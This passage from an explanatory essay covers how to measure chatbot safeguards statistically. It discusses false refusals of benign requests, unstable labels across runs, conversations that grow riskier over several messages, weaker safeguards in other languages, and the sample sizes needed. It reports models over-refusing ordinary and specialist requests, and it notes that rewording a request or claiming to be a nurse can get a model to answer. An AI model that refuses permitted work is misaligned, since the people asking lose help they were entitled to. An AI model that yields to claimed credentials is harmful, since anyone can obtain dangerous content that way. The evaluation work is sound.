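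Larsen found a similar dependence over a few tries. Three of his four models refused about 80% of the harmful prompts. If the runs were independent, only about a third of the prompts would get the same label five times in a row. At a common randomness setting, between 80% and 89% of them got the same label all five times. Labels were unstable for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text but for none of the 15 self-harm prompts, so a developer removing copyrighted text has more reason to test each prompt several times.

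Real users also reword their requests. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so the outcomes of ten different wordings should be less dependent on one another than the outcomes of ten identical requests. But a service may suspend someone after several blocked requests. Ideally, the evaluator would measure how often a *person* gets the content before giving up or losing access.

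Long conversations are harder still. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests but handled 60% of longer conversations well. If each message had a constant 0.7% chance of failure, it would take about 73 messages for the success rate to fall to 60%, and these conversations had only several messages. The grading differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that later messages are riskier than single requests. Multiplying the single-request failure rate by the number of messages would therefore understate the problem.

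### Languages and user groups

All four tests in the checklist report results by the subject of the request but not by who is asking. Zhang and colleagues used only English and acknowledge that safeguards may be weaker in languages with less training data. An overall average can hide such a weakness. If 5% of target requests are in a language where sensitivity is 50%, and the rest are in languages where it is 99%, overall sensitivity is still 96.6%.

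Testing a few languages properly is more useful than adding a few prompts in many. If a test spreads 1,000 target requests evenly over 20 languages, each language gets 50, and a system that stopped all 50 in one language would have shown only that its sensitivity in that language is probably above 94%. It makes sense to start with languages that are common on the service or in which the safety classifier had little training data.

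Translated prompts are a useful start because they give every language the same request, but they leave out local slang, drug names and ways of hinting at a subject. Native speakers should therefore write some of the prompts themselves, and so should specialists. One prompt in Health-ORSC-Bench, which 21 models refused, concerns how a "breathing-specialist's assertions subtly redirect lay understanding" of climate. A patient or doctor seems unlikely to write that. The refusal rate on such prompts may reflect their strange wording more than how models handle health questions.

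An evaluator can test whether a system treats groups differently by sending the same request with and without a line such as "I'm a nurse on a poisons ward". The evaluator should also add the line to target requests. If it halves false refusals but also doubles misses, the line has made the system more likely to answer anyone who claims to be a nurse.

### How many prompts a claim needs

A test that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent requests is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

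$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a system refuses fewer than 0.05% of benign requests, an evaluator needs to test about 6,000 of them and see no refusals. With one refusal, the number rises to about 9,500, and with two, to about 12,600. These sample sizes don't hold if the prompts are variations on a few templates.

Repeated runs cause the same difficulty. Weidener and colleagues ran 15 plainly harmful prompts five times on each model. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for each. That interval treats the 75 runs as independent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, the effective number of observations is

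$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{75}{1 + 4\rho}$$

The effective sample size is 75 when $\rho$ is 0, 18 when it is 0.8, and 15 when it is 1. Models usually give the same verdict on the same prompt, so 15 is much closer to the truth than 75. A perfect score on 15 prompts supports only a sensitivity above about 82%. Even that may be too high, because the 15 prompts came from eight templates, and a perfect score on eight supports only a sensitivity above about 69%.

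Weidener and colleagues dealt with this elsewhere in the paper. They estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The interval was 15 to 30 when they treated each prompt as a unit, and 6 to 78 when they treated each model as a unit. They call the wider interval the honest one.

Comparing two good systems takes far more requests than testing one. Suppose one refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests and the other 0.1%. An evaluator using a separate random sample for each system would need about 47,000 requests per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

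### What small, hard sets are good for

Despite these numbers, a benchmark of 141 prompts can still be useful for finding false refusals. In the earlier example, the system refuses 40% of benign neighbors and 0.05% of other benign requests, so an evaluator would need to test two or three neighbors on average to find a false refusal, compared with 2,000 other benign requests. Specialists can also check a small set line by line, which is impractical with 31,920 prompts.

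Small sets are especially good for showing what has changed. When Weidener and colleagues gave the same 141 prompts to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the newer model refused 23 prompts that the older one had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. Twenty-one of the 23 were benign. A developer could read them all in an afternoon and look for a common cause.

For the most dangerous content, a single failure may be enough to justify action. If one of 15 prompts gets a model to produce a working pathogen protocol, developers don't need a precise failure rate to know the model needs fixing.

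A benchmark made of deliberately difficult prompts can't estimate the refusal rate in ordinary use. Choosing prompts that current models refuse also tends to make newer models look better on them, partly because some of the original refusals happened by chance. Developers can also train on published prompts, which is why *OR-Bench* plans regular updates.

### A design for one adequate study

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a general chatbot withholds help with biological weapons. Under the QUADAS criteria, the ideal study would have experts judge every request made to the service over a month. That is impossible, but the developer can answer most of the same questions using separate samples.

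| Sample | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, chosen at random from a month of traffic | 20,000 | False refusals in everyday use |
| Benign neighbors from eight lines of work, 250 from each | 2,000 | False refusals for each kind of specialist |
| Target requests at four levels of severity, 300 at each | 1,200 | Sensitivity on the first try |
| Neighbors and target requests in four other languages, 300 of each per language | 2,400 | Differences between languages |
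| Target requests that a tester may reword up to nine times | 300 | Protection against persistent users |
| Ten-message conversations, half of them harmless | 600 | Errors that build up over a conversation |

This comes to about 35,000 messages for each system. If the false refusal rate on ordinary requests is 0.05%, the first sample should contain about ten false refusals, which gives an interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.09%. With 250 neighbors from each line of work, the margin of error is at most about six percentage points, small enough to detect whether toxicologists fare much worse than teachers. At each level of severity, 300 target requests without a miss would support a sensitivity above 99%. Supporting 99.9% for the worst level would require 3,000 such requests. Experts may not be able to write that many different ones, and if they can't, the developer should claim only 99%.

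Many people should write the prompts, with a limit on how many come from any one person or template. Before the first run, the evaluators should publish the policy, the four response grades, the system's settings and the exclusion rules. The harmful prompts can stay private. Weidener and colleagues published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each of their 15 harmful prompts, so that anyone with approved access can check that the text hasn't changed.

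If the study compares several systems, each should receive the same prompts within the same few days, through the route customers use, with any filters switched on. The evaluators should record the date and version, because a provider can change a filter without renaming the model. Two people who don't know which system wrote a response should grade a random sample from each part of the study, along with every response the automated scorer flags. The evaluators can then use those grades to correct the scorer's errors.

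The report should give the raw counts for every sample and grade, including requests that failed for technical reasons. Readers can then weight the false refusal rates by the mix of requests on their own service and calculate the share of blocks that are correct at several prevalence levels. After an update, the developer can rerun the same prompts to see what changed, but should add new target requests each time, since the developer may have used the old ones to guide the update.
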